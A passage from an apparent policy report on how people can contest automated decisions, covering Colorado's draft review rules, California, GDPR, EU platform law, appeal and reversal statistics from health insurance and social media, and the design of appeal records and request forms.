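- whether the harm is reversible
- how much a look at the primary evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility of the review
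- whether qualified reviewers are available

No single factor was decisive, and the deployer had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. Without that burden of proof, the factors could support almost any result. For a landlord with ten apartments and one employee, the size of the business and the shortage of reviewers count against a review, while the loss of a home counts heavily for it. The draft did not say how to weigh these factors. Size matters more in Colorado than in California because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, Colorado's law applies regardless of revenue or number of customers and also covers nonprofits.

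The draft presumed that a human review was reasonable when the decision was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", unless the deployer could show that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The draft treated the tenant's loss of housing as such a denial. The last exception needs care, because a landlord who is sure that no letter could change the decision is in effect deciding the appeal before reading it.

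The draft did not define a basic human need. SIFMA proposed defining it as food, shelter, clothing and medical care, with an assurance that lending would never qualify. The Chamber wanted a similar assurance that employment would not automatically qualify. A definition would help both sides, but a blanket exclusion for lending would produce odd results. A family refused a mortgage may lose a home, just as a family refused a lease may, while being refused a loan for a holiday does much less harm. The draft's wording could take account of what the loan was for.

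### Time, reasons and records

The 45-day limit starts only when the tenant requests a review. Under the August draft, the landlord had up to 30 days after the decision to send the notice. A tenant who then asked for the data might wait another 45 days for it, and the review could take 45 more. The total could reach 120 days, not counting the time the tenant needs to read the material and write the requests. That is longer than many notice periods for leaving an apartment.

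Many appeals would therefore be worth bringing only if the decision were stayed. The August draft required a stay "where possible", both during a review and while the deployer corrected the data. SIFMA argued that the statute contains no such duty and that the state had exceeded its powers. The Chamber said stays would disrupt lending, hiring and letting, and worried that someone could prolong one indefinitely by submitting a new correction each time the last one failed. A limit on repeated requests would address that concern without abolishing stays.

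Stays also suit some decisions much better than others. If the landlord suspends a refusal to renew, the tenant stays in the apartment, but if a bank suspends a refusal to lend, the applicant still has no loan. An employer that suspended a rejection would have to keep the job open for up to 45 days and might lose the candidate it had chosen. The Chamber's objection is much stronger for new applications than for decisions that would take away something the person already has.

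Even SIFMA supported the 10-day and 45-day limits, which its members already follow under similar laws. The Chamber wanted an extension for complex reviews, such as those that require a software audit. Colorado's privacy law allows extensions, but the extra time would hurt the tenant unless the decision were stayed during the review.

After the review, the deployer had to tell the person whether the decision stood, what kind of review it had carried out, which factors it had considered and why. The reasons had to address the evidence and could not simply repeat the software's general logic. In the tenant's case, the reviewer would have to explain why the letter about the two dismissed violations made no difference, not just say "your score was below 60."

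The deployer also had to keep a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the available evidence, the reviewer's access to information about the system, the result and a written justification. The Chamber objected that such detailed records could expose businesses in later lawsuits. They could, but they would also protect a landlord whose reviewer had done the job properly. Without timestamps, an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer spent an hour on the letter or closed the file after ten seconds.

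The Chamber rightly criticized the draft for stating that a full reversal indicates that the review was meaningful. It feared that readers would infer that a review was not meaningful if it confirmed the decision, and asked the state to rule this out. Reversals are weak evidence of a meaningful review in any case, since a careless reviewer can approve every appeal.

### The case for fuller reasons

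The consumer groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay focused on what people learn before they ask for a review. They argued that people can't use the right to correct data unless they see the specific data behind the decision, and urged the state to be as prescriptive as possible about notices. They also noted that lawmakers had already weakened the law to ease the burden on businesses, and argued that the remaining rights should therefore be read broadly.

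Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of Kerry Thornhill's comment on the October draft, gives the example of an applicant who learns that the records show four months of relevant experience, against a requirement of twelve. The applicant can check the records or question whether the employer counted correctly, but would have nothing to investigate if told only that the employer considered "employment information". Thornhill also separates the factors that produced the software's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. For example, a low score might come from a short work history, but the employer still chose to reject everyone with a low score.

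Business groups answered that detailed notices would help fraudsters and reveal trade secrets. SIFMA was especially concerned that scores, inferences and inputs together could show criminals how to evade a bank's fraud checks. This is a real risk for fraud detection, but a poor reason not to tell a tenant that the landlord has recorded three violations. At the October hearing, EPIC counsel Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

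### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy regulations instead give people the right to opt out of automated technology for significant decisions, which means the business has to decide another way. Under the "human appeal exception" in section 7221(b)(1), a business does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the system's output, and the person appealing must have an easy way to submit information.

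None of this applies if a human was properly involved before the decision. California's test requires that person to understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority over the decision. A property manager who understands the score and can override it still fails the test if they never look at the rest of the file.

A manager who passes the test can still make a mistake, and the tenant then has no appeal under these rules. This is the largest practical difference from Colorado, where a careful manager makes it harder to prove that the software mattered but does not automatically end the right to appeal. California in effect relies on a competent human at the start instead of a reviewer afterwards. In the landlord's case that reliance would be misplaced, because the manager's file did not contain the letter either.

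California's rules are narrower in other ways. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only to businesses with at least about $28 million in annual revenue, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They cover decisions to provide or deny a service, so they probably do not apply to a landlord who offers an apartment but asks for a higher deposit. Colorado's law can cover such terms. California's rules also leave out insurance and essential government services. Employers do not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for a tool that only assesses a candidate's ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

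### The GDPR and the British version

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented or when a law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own safeguards.

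Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not describe the reviewer. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. This is close to a fresh review. Colorado's store-card shopper would be better off under this standard, and the GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the regulation covers. Article 22(3) also has no exception for reviews that are commercially unreasonable.

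Article 22 is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply if a loan officer takes a genuine part in the decision, even if the officer nearly always follows the score. Under the same guidelines, a token gesture does not count as taking part, which raises the same problem of proof as in Colorado.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. For every such decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

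The British text also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. This statutory definition makes it harder for an organisation to argue that a quick signature is enough. But the Act, like Article 22(3), contains little about the reviewer's training or independence, and it does not require the organisation to suspend a decision while it is being reviewed.

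### Online platforms, platform workers and high-risk AI

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers people whose posts or accounts an online platform has restricted. The platform must let them complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months, and must reverse an unjustified decision without undue delay. This right applies whether or not software made the original decision. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. Software can therefore help, which Colorado's August draft would have forbidden. Small platforms are generally exempt. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, which neither Colorado nor California offers.

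Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app. It covers decisions that software took or supported, so a manager's involvement does not remove these rights. Workers can ask for an explanation from a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned reply.

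If an appeal shows that a decision infringed the worker's rights, the directive also requires the platform to correct the decision or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Under such a duty, the landlord would have had to address the missing database field. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a country is late, a courier will generally struggle to rely on the directive directly against a private platform.

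The EU's AI Act offers less than the GDPR to someone who wants a decision changed. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty covers how the system is used and does not create a right of appeal. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The explanation may help them challenge the decision under the GDPR, but the Act does not oblige anyone to reconsider it.

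The Act's high-risk list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It does not name private tenancies, although a score that predicts missed rent might count as a credit score. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the digital omnibus amendments postpone them to December 2, 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are also postponed. A person refused a loan in the meantime would do better to start with the GDPR.

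## Whether people who are wrongly refused appeal

Almost all the rights described above require the person affected to make a request. If a wrongly refused tenant does not ask for a review, the reviewer never sees the file, so the quality of the review makes no difference.

Suppose an organisation wrongly refuses 2,000 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal, 200 mistakes reach a reviewer. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, they correct 120 mistakes, or 6 per cent of the original 2,000. Of the 1,880 people who remain wrongly refused, 80 lost their appeal and 1,800 never appealed.

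The share of wrongful refusals corrected is the appeal rate among wrongly refused people multiplied by the share of mistakes that reviewers catch (0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06). The table shows the effect of doubling the appeal rate and of raising the catch rate from 60 per cent to the maximum of 100.

| Change | Wrong refusals | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Mistakes corrected | Share corrected | Mistakes left |
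|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 6% | 1,880 |
| Twice as many wrong refusals | 4,000 | 400 | 240 | 6% | 3,760 |
| Twice the appeal rate | 2,000 | 400 | 240 | 12% | 1,760 |
| Reviewers catch every mistake | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 10% | 1,800 |
| Twice the appeal rate and perfect reviewers | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 20% | 1,600 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 90 per cent of the mistakes in place, because they see only the cases that are appealed. If reviewers already catch more than half of the mistakes they see, doubling the appeal rate helps more than perfecting the review, provided the extra appeals don't make them less careful. In the second row, the software gets worse and the number of successful appeals doubles, which managers could mistake for a sign that the appeals process is working better.

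### Health insurance in the United States

An appeal rate of 10 per cent is close to the real figure in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. These plans often require prior authorization, so the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials at least in part. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9 per cent of all denials.

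A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The appeal then supplied the missing information, as the tenant's letter was meant to do.

Newer figures cover 2025 but only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives reversal rates of 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent for privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43 per cent for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent may reflect differences in what the two datasets cover. Insurers had to publish percentages but not counts, so one that reports no successful appeals may have received no appeals at all.

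Medicare Advantage may have the highest rate because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the plan confirms its denial on appeal. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to look more carefully the first time.

People appeal far less often when the insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 85 million denied claims from providers in the insurers' networks and at least 262,982 appeals, a rate of about 0.3 per cent. It says insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials, although its counts give 63 per cent. On either figure, appeals reversed about one denial in 900.

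This makes patients look more passive than they are. Many denials are administrative, such as those for duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5 per cent of recorded reasons concern medical necessity. If a provider files a new claim and the insurer pays it, the old one still counts as denied. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults in 2025. About a fifth said an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of that group had appealed. The survey is probably the better guide to refusals that people notice and care about, but few of those invited took part, and people who fought a denial may be more likely to remember it.

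These figures cover appeals against insurers, some of which use software, but don't separate software's decisions from those of staff. The use of AI in claims review is growing, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with such technology.

### Online platforms in Europe

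The numbers are much larger under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30 per cent. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision in 39.1 per cent of them. The reversal rate was 9.6 per cent at YouTube, 46.2 per cent at TikTok and 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

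Software made many of the original decisions, but it is hard to say how many. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared platforms' transparency reports with the individual decisions the platforms file in an EU database. TikTok's moderation was mostly fully automated. X described nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but listed no fully automated decisions in the database.

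Hardly any users take their dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes over six large social media services and received more than 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these would raise the users' success rate to 88 per cent, but most of those wins show only that the platform failed to respond.

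The centre's overall disagreement rate of 59 per cent varied by type of case. Most of the reviewed cases were about posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 63 per cent of these. For removed posts the figure was 52 per cent. For suspended accounts, probably the most serious loss for a user, it was 35 per cent, based on fewer than 150 reviewed cases out of more than 5,000 eligible.

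Winning may also change nothing, because these rulings do not bind the platforms. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, and in 72.1 per cent of those in which it reviewed the substance. But the share of complainants who got what they wanted ranged from 69 per cent at TikTok to under 7 per cent at Meta's platforms.

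### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so one cannot infer from the Medicare Advantage figures that about 80 per cent of all denials are wrong. Patients suing UnitedHealth over its use of an algorithm have made a similar inference. A doctor with strong evidence is more likely to appeal than one who knows the request was weak, which would make the unappealed denials more accurate than the appealed ones. But many patients with strong cases may never have learned that they could appeal.

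The reversal rate is a poor measure of the software or the reviewers, because it can change with the number of rightly refused people who appeal even when both perform equally well. In the example of the 10,000 refusals, the true error rate is 20 per cent, and reviewers correct 120 of the 200 mistakes that reach them. If nobody else appeals, the reversal rate is 60 per cent. If 400 rightly refused people also appeal and lose, it falls to 20 per cent, and if 1,000 do, it falls to 10 per cent.

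Even assuming that every Medicare Advantage appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, to about 98 per cent, if all of them were. The top of that range is implausible, but the appeal figures alone can't rule it out.

Differences between types of care don't settle the matter either. According to KFF, patients and providers in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials for medical equipment in 2022 but won 63.9 per cent of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 per cent and won 26.3 per cent. This might suggest that only the strongest cases are appealed where appeals are rare, but hospital outpatient services had both a low appeal rate (6.6 per cent) and the lowest success rate (22.2 per cent).

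TikTok's figures allow a rough comparison between the number of mistakes it makes and the number of decisions it reverses after complaints. Platforms have to report the precision of their automated moderation, which is the share of flagged items that broke the rules. Trujillo and colleagues list TikTok's as 97.6 per cent, so about 2.4 per cent of its actions should be mistakes. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions on its own initiative in six months, which implies about 6.2 million mistakes. In the same period, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints.

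A reversal rate of 46 per cent is compatible with an error rate of around 3 per cent, because only a small share of decisions led to a complaint. But the reversals alone outnumber the mistakes implied by TikTok's precision figure, and they exclude mistakes that nobody appealed. The reversals and the precision figure may not cover the same decisions, since some complaints concern earlier actions or posts that TikTok declined to remove. Trujillo and colleagues also urge caution with all these data. Still, a regulator could reasonably ask TikTok to explain the gap.

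### Why people do not appeal

Some people never learn that there is anything to appeal. A job applicant rejected by software may hear nothing and assume that someone better got the job. Others receive a notice but cannot tell from it what went wrong, like the tenant who failed to meet "internal criteria".

Even people who know about the refusal may not know that they can appeal. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, people who had not appealed often thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. An earlier survey, reported in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024), questioned people who had received a bill for care they thought their insurance should cover. More than half of those who did not challenge the bill were unsure whether they could.

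Even fewer people know they can appeal to someone outside the insurer. KFF cites a 2023 survey in which 34 per cent of people with marketplace insurance believed they had this right, compared with 58 per cent of people in Medicare. In 2024, marketplace patients took only about 4 per cent of failed appeals to an outside reviewer. Ignorance explains only part of this low rate, because federal rules also limit outside review to disputes over medical necessity.

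The belief that appeals are futile is often wrong, but not always, and most people don't know whether it is true of their own insurer. It would be a serious mistake for a Medicare Advantage patient whose plan is run by Centene, which reversed more than 90 per cent of appealed denials in 2025. It is more understandable in a marketplace customer of Health Care Service Corporation, which reversed 16 per cent.

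Appeals also take time that people may not have. Nearly 80 per cent of those who had received a decision on a prior authorization appeal told the Commonwealth Fund that it took two weeks or longer, and most appeals over bills took at least a month. Even a free appeal can become expensive if the bill comes due before the insurer decides. Some people in the Fund's focus groups said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors in the meantime. One man, Oscar, paid for his laboratory tests because he was afraid a dispute might hurt his credit.

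Social media users describe similar obstacles. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 of 519 users chose not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply. Several of those who did appeal said they never received a reply.

Fear of retaliation is harder to measure. A tenant who needs the landlord's goodwill for next year's lease, or a courier who depends on an app for work, has an obvious reason not to appeal. The Digital Services Act adds a formal penalty by letting platforms stop handling complaints from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.5 million. Reviewers need protection from junk complaints, but YouTube decides which complaints are junk, and it has the lowest reversal rate among the large platforms. It is unknown whether this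 penalty discourages people with good cases from appealing.

There is less evidence on who is least likely to appeal. The Medicare Advantage counts are totals for each insurer's contracts, so they do not show patients' income, education or language. One focus group member worried about older people and others "who don't have the help or the resources". This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion. If these people also have more gaps in their records, they would be wrongly refused more often as well as being less likely to appeal.

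### Appeals written with AI

Language models could remove some of these obstacles. Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, describes AI as a way for patients to fight insurers that use AI to deny care. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, a newsletter for patients, gives the example of an insurer that won't pay for an MRI until the patient has had an X-ray. A California regulator has already overturned a decision of that kind, and the patient's AI tool can reuse the regulator's wording in the appeal. Few patients would find that ruling on their own, and hiring someone to look for it could cost more than the MRI.

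This help reaches people who already know they can appeal and are willing to, but it does much less for someone who never received a notice or is afraid of the landlord.

The evidence that AI has increased the number of appeals is weak. The Medicare Advantage appeal rate went from 11.7 per cent in 2023 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and the 2025 figures do not include the number of appeals. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but between those months it started accepting disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and it attributes the March peak to user groups. None of these counts distinguish appeals written with AI from other appeals, so it is reasonable to worry about extra work for reviewers, but nobody has yet measured it well.

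In the earlier example, suppose 400 rightly refused people appeal alongside the 200 wrongly refused ones, making 600 appeals. If AI doubles both groups, there are 1,200 appeals, and reviewers who still catch 60 per cent of the mistakes correct 240 instead of 120. But if the organisation hires no more reviewers and the rushed ones catch only 30 per cent, they still correct 120 mistakes while reviewing twice as many files, and people probably wait longer for an answer.

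Reviewers may once have taken a clear, well-argued appeal as a sign of a strong case, which favoured educated people. With AI, almost anyone can now send one, and some letters may cite rules that don't exist. Reviewers will have to rely more on the evidence, such as the document that closed the investigation into the tenant, and less on how well the person argues. Reviewing appeals this way takes longer but is fairer.

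### Correcting mistakes without an appeal

An organisation can take a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed and have a reviewer decide each one again. Because the sample is random, the results can show how often unappealed refusals are wrong, which the reversal rate cannot show.

In the example with 600 appeals, 9,400 refusals remain unappealed, and 1,800 of them (19 per cent) are wrong. A random sample of 400 unappealed refusals would contain about 77 wrong ones, give or take about 15. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of mistakes would find about 46 and put the error rate at under 12 per cent. The organisation therefore has to estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch before it can trust the result, perhaps by having a second person check some of the same files.

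A sampled file like the tenant's would still lack the letter, so sampling can reveal missing facts only if the reviewer looks outside the file, for instance by calling the tenant or asking the investigators how each case ended. This takes more work per case, but it is better to examine 100 refusals properly than to reread 400 incomplete files.

Reviewing the sample corrects few mistakes by itself. Reopening similar cases once a reviewer has found the cause of an error corrects more. If 500 of the 2,000 wrong refusals happened because the database had no field for dismissed violations, the landlord could search for every refusal that relied on a violation and check how the investigation ended. Correcting those 500 would fix four times as many refusals as all the individual appeals. A single successful appeal could start the same search, although robo-debt showed that an organisation can also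 lose individual cases without changing its practice.

Platforms can also use successful appeals to decide which decisions to check first. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms study patterns in outside bodies' rulings to find inconsistently applied policies and automated thresholds that need adjusting. For example, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 per cent of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods. That is a good reason to check a sample of such removals, though it does not mean that 65 per cent of all of them are wrong.

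Medicare Advantage already sends failed appeals to an independent reviewer automatically, though the patient or doctor still has to make the first appeal. A landlord or public agency could go further and send its most serious refusals, such as those that leave someone without a home, to a second person whether or not anyone appeals. Reviewing every rejected store card application this way would be too expensive. The organisation's lawyers may also dislike automatic reviews, since a deployer that looks for its own mistakes creates a record of them.

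## What the appeal software must do

The reviewer has to know what the landlord knew when it refused the tenant, whether the case comes from an appeal or a random sample. So the software should save that information on the day of the decision. Later it has to take in the tenant's objection, show both to the reviewer, and send the result to the systems that control the lease.

### The decision record

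The software should save a copy of the file as it stood at the time of the decision, prevent anyone from editing that copy, and store any later corrections beside it. Staff correct entries, the developer updates the model and the landlord may move the threshold, so without the copy, a reviewer who opens the file six weeks later could be looking at different facts from those behind the score of 45.

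| Field | Entry for the tenant |
|---|---|
| Decision and dates | Lease not renewed; decided February 1, takes effect March 31 |
| Data used | Three violations and one late payment, each with its date |
| Source of each item | Office staff for the violations, rent ledger for the payment |
| Known gaps | No results of investigations |
| System | Name, developer and version number |
| Settings | Threshold of 60, and any factor that leads to automatic refusal |
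| Output | Score of 45, labelled a poor risk |
| Human role | The manager who approved the refusal, what the manager saw and when, and the manager's reasons |
| Notice | Exact text, date and channels |

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law required deployers to tell people much of this on request, including the version number and the name of every data source. Crenshaw objected to a similar duty in the October draft, arguing that a business with many suppliers may find it impossible to trace every source, and asked for categories such as "public records" instead. A category would not help a tenant find the court or database that holds the mistake. Labelling each item with the supplier's name as the data arrive takes little work. Tracing the data further back depends on what the suppliers disclose, so the objection is partly valid there, though the landlord could make disclosure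 a condition of the contract.

The saved copy is a privacy risk because it puts a person's rent history, scores and perhaps criminal record in one place. The landlord should limit who can open it, log each time somebody does, and delete it once the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed.

### Reasons a tenant can dispute

Suppose the notice's only explanation were "our system uses rental history and payment behaviour to estimate the risk of missed rent". That is true of every tenant the landlord scored, including those it accepted, so no evidence from this tenant could disprove it. A chart ranking the factors by average importance has the same problem. The tenant needs statements about their own case that evidence could disprove.

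Australian administrative law offers a useful model. According to Lyons and colleagues, a person can ask a government agency for a statement of reasons that sets out its findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A notice on the same pattern might read:

> We will not renew your lease, which ends on March 31. An automated system gave you 45 points out of 100, and we renew at 60 or more. You lost 45 points for three rule violations, which our staff recorded on April 3, June 18 and September 9, and 10 points for paying November's rent late. Our records do not include the results of investigations. A property manager saw the score and approved the decision on February 1.

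The tenant can check each of these sentences against their own papers, and the one about investigations leads them to the mistake. The August draft required a notice to say when a refusal resulted from incomplete information and what else the deployer needed. That rule would not have helped here, because the landlord did not know this tenant's file was incomplete. But the landlord could have known that its database had no field for the results of investigations, and could say so in every notice.

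Some explanation tools show people what they would have to change to get a different result, which researchers call recourse. Lyons and colleagues describe one that produces a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse the model's prediction. For this tenant the list would include having one violation fewer, which would bring the score to exactly 60. This is useless as advice for next year, since the tenant did nothing wrong on two of the three occasions, but it would help with the appeal because the tenant would learn that proving one dismissal is enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats contesting a decision as the counterpart of recourse. Recourse helps people meet the system's requirements, while people contesting a decision need information that lets them examine how the organisation reached it and intervene where it judged them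 wrongly.

Businesses object most strongly to revealing the score. Crenshaw argued that people could use scores to reverse-engineer a proprietary model, and wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind the scores. Reverse-engineering could happen with a system as simple as the landlord's. If a neighbour with two violations and one late payment scored 60, the two tenants could compare notices and work out that each violation lowers the score by 15 points. They could do little harm with this, unlike a criminal studying a bank's fraud checks, because tenants do not control what the landlord's staff record.

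The August draft let deployers withhold trade secrets but required them to tell the person that they had done so. Developers had to find a way to give deployers enough information without revealing the secrets. A company that does business in California may have little left to protect. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's right of access covers the system's parameters, its output for that person and how the business used the output.

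### Testing the system from outside

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people who receive an adverse decision a sandbox as well as a notice. In the sandbox, a closed copy of the system, they could submit altered versions of their data and see whether the assessment changes. It would return scores, confidence intervals and percentiles, but nothing about the model's internal workings or training data. If a small change in wording produced a different outcome, the person would have documented grounds for an appeal, because the system would seem to be reacting to the words and not their meaning. An employer would then have to explain why the difference was legitimate, even if the score was only advice to a human decision-maker.

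This would be most useful with software that reads free text, such as job applications. The tenant could change three violations to one and see the score rise to 75, but that would show only that the violations affected the score. The tenant would still need the letter to prove that two of them should not count.

*Beyond Explanation* would reduce the risk of exposing the model by limiting the number of tests and offering them only to people with an adverse decision. These limits work less well against a group than against one person, because 500 refused applicants with 20 tests each could pool 10,000 results. A landlord could probably accept that risk, but a bank might reasonably keep its fraud checks out of the sandbox and let an independent examiner run the tests.

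### The request form

The link in the notice should open a form that already lists the facts from the decision record, with a button beside each to mark it wrong. The tenant marks two violations, attaches the letter and adds a short explanation. The form also needs room for objections that are not about facts.

| What the tenant disputes | Example | What the landlord does |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "An investigation cleared me of two of these violations." | Corrects the record, runs the decision again and has a reviewer consider the result |
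| An inference | "I paid late once because my bank blocked the transfer. That doesn't mean I'll stop paying." | Has a reviewer weigh the explanation |
| The rule itself | "A noise complaint shouldn't cost more points than late rent." | Has a reviewer decide this case and refers the rule to whoever set it |

The tenant should not have to know which row applies. A free-text box is enough, and the landlord's staff can sort the objections. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether people should be able to contest the training data or how the developer derived the model. Few tenants could assess either, but a tenants' association might, so the form should allow such objections.

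The August draft required deployers to let people send a request at any hour, in few steps and without opening a new account. Deployers had to offer at least two ways to send it and use the language in which they normally dealt with the person. A tenant without internet access could phone or write for instructions, which the landlord had to provide within 24 hours. Staff should enter such a request in the same queue as the online ones, under the date it arrived, so that people who use the post are not always last.

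After submitting the request, the tenant needs a receipt, a named contact, the deadline for a decision, and confirmation of whether the refusal is on hold. A status page can show all this and let the tenant add documents later. Tenants who appealed by post should get the same information by letter.

The landlord also has to verify that the request comes from the tenant, since the reply may contain a payment history. Under the draft, how strict the identity check had to be depended on how sensitive the data were and how much harm a mix-up could cause. The check had to be free, so a deployer that insisted on a notarised statement had to pay for it. Here the reference number from the notice and a code texted to the tenant's phone would probably be enough.

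Someone could also forge a letter, and AI has made convincing forgeries easy to produce. The reviewer can check a letter by calling whoever carried out the investigation, which is more reliable than looking for signs of editing. The draft let deployers refuse a request for data or a correction if they had documented, good-faith reasons to consider the request fraudulent or abusive, but they had to give the person those reasons.

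Evidence also raises privacy questions. Under the draft, a deployer could use documents supplied for a correction only to check whether the data were accurate. A landlord that asked for a bank statement to verify one payment could not use the rest of the statement in the tenant's next score. The letter about the investigation may also name the neighbours who complained, so the form should let the tenant black out their names.

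### How people respond to appeal forms

The best evidence on form design comes from a field experiment on Reddit, where volunteer moderators ban users and hear their appeals. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) found in *AppealMod* that a user could appeal in moments, while a moderator might spend a long time investigating. They built a form with questions about the user's past behaviour and understanding of the community's rules, and hid each appeal from moderators until the user had completed the form. For four months, they randomly assigned users appealing bans from r/pics, a community of over 29 million, to either this form or Reddit's usual process.

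About 70 per cent of users who got the form gave up on their appeals. Users who wrote abusive appeals were especially likely to give up, and 91.3 per cent of abusive appeals never reached a moderator. Moderators saw only 30 per cent of the appeals from the group that got the form, but granted roughly as many as in the group without the form.

The form was clearly a success for the moderators, but it is less clear that it was fair to users. Moderators granted about as many appeals as before, but not necessarily to the same kinds of people. Some users with good cases may have given up, while others with weaker cases may have won by filling in the form well. Because the moderators granted about the same number of appeals from a smaller pool, the reversal rate among the appeals they saw also roughly tripled.

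A landlord should be careful about copying this form. The Reddit moderators wanted to know whether users had reflected on what they had done, which makes sense for someone who broke a rule but not for a tenant cleared of a violation. The useful part is the questions that show people what the reviewer will consider, which designers call scaffolding. The landlord can ask "Do you have a letter or email about this?" and still pass the appeal to the reviewer if the tenant leaves the answer blank.

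Earlier research is less encouraging about form design. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people contested content moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. No design made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or gave people a greater feeling of control. But as Atreja and colleagues point out, the scenarios were hypothetical and nothing the participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better form does not make up for an appeal that always fails, but it does not show how people would feel about an appeal they could win.

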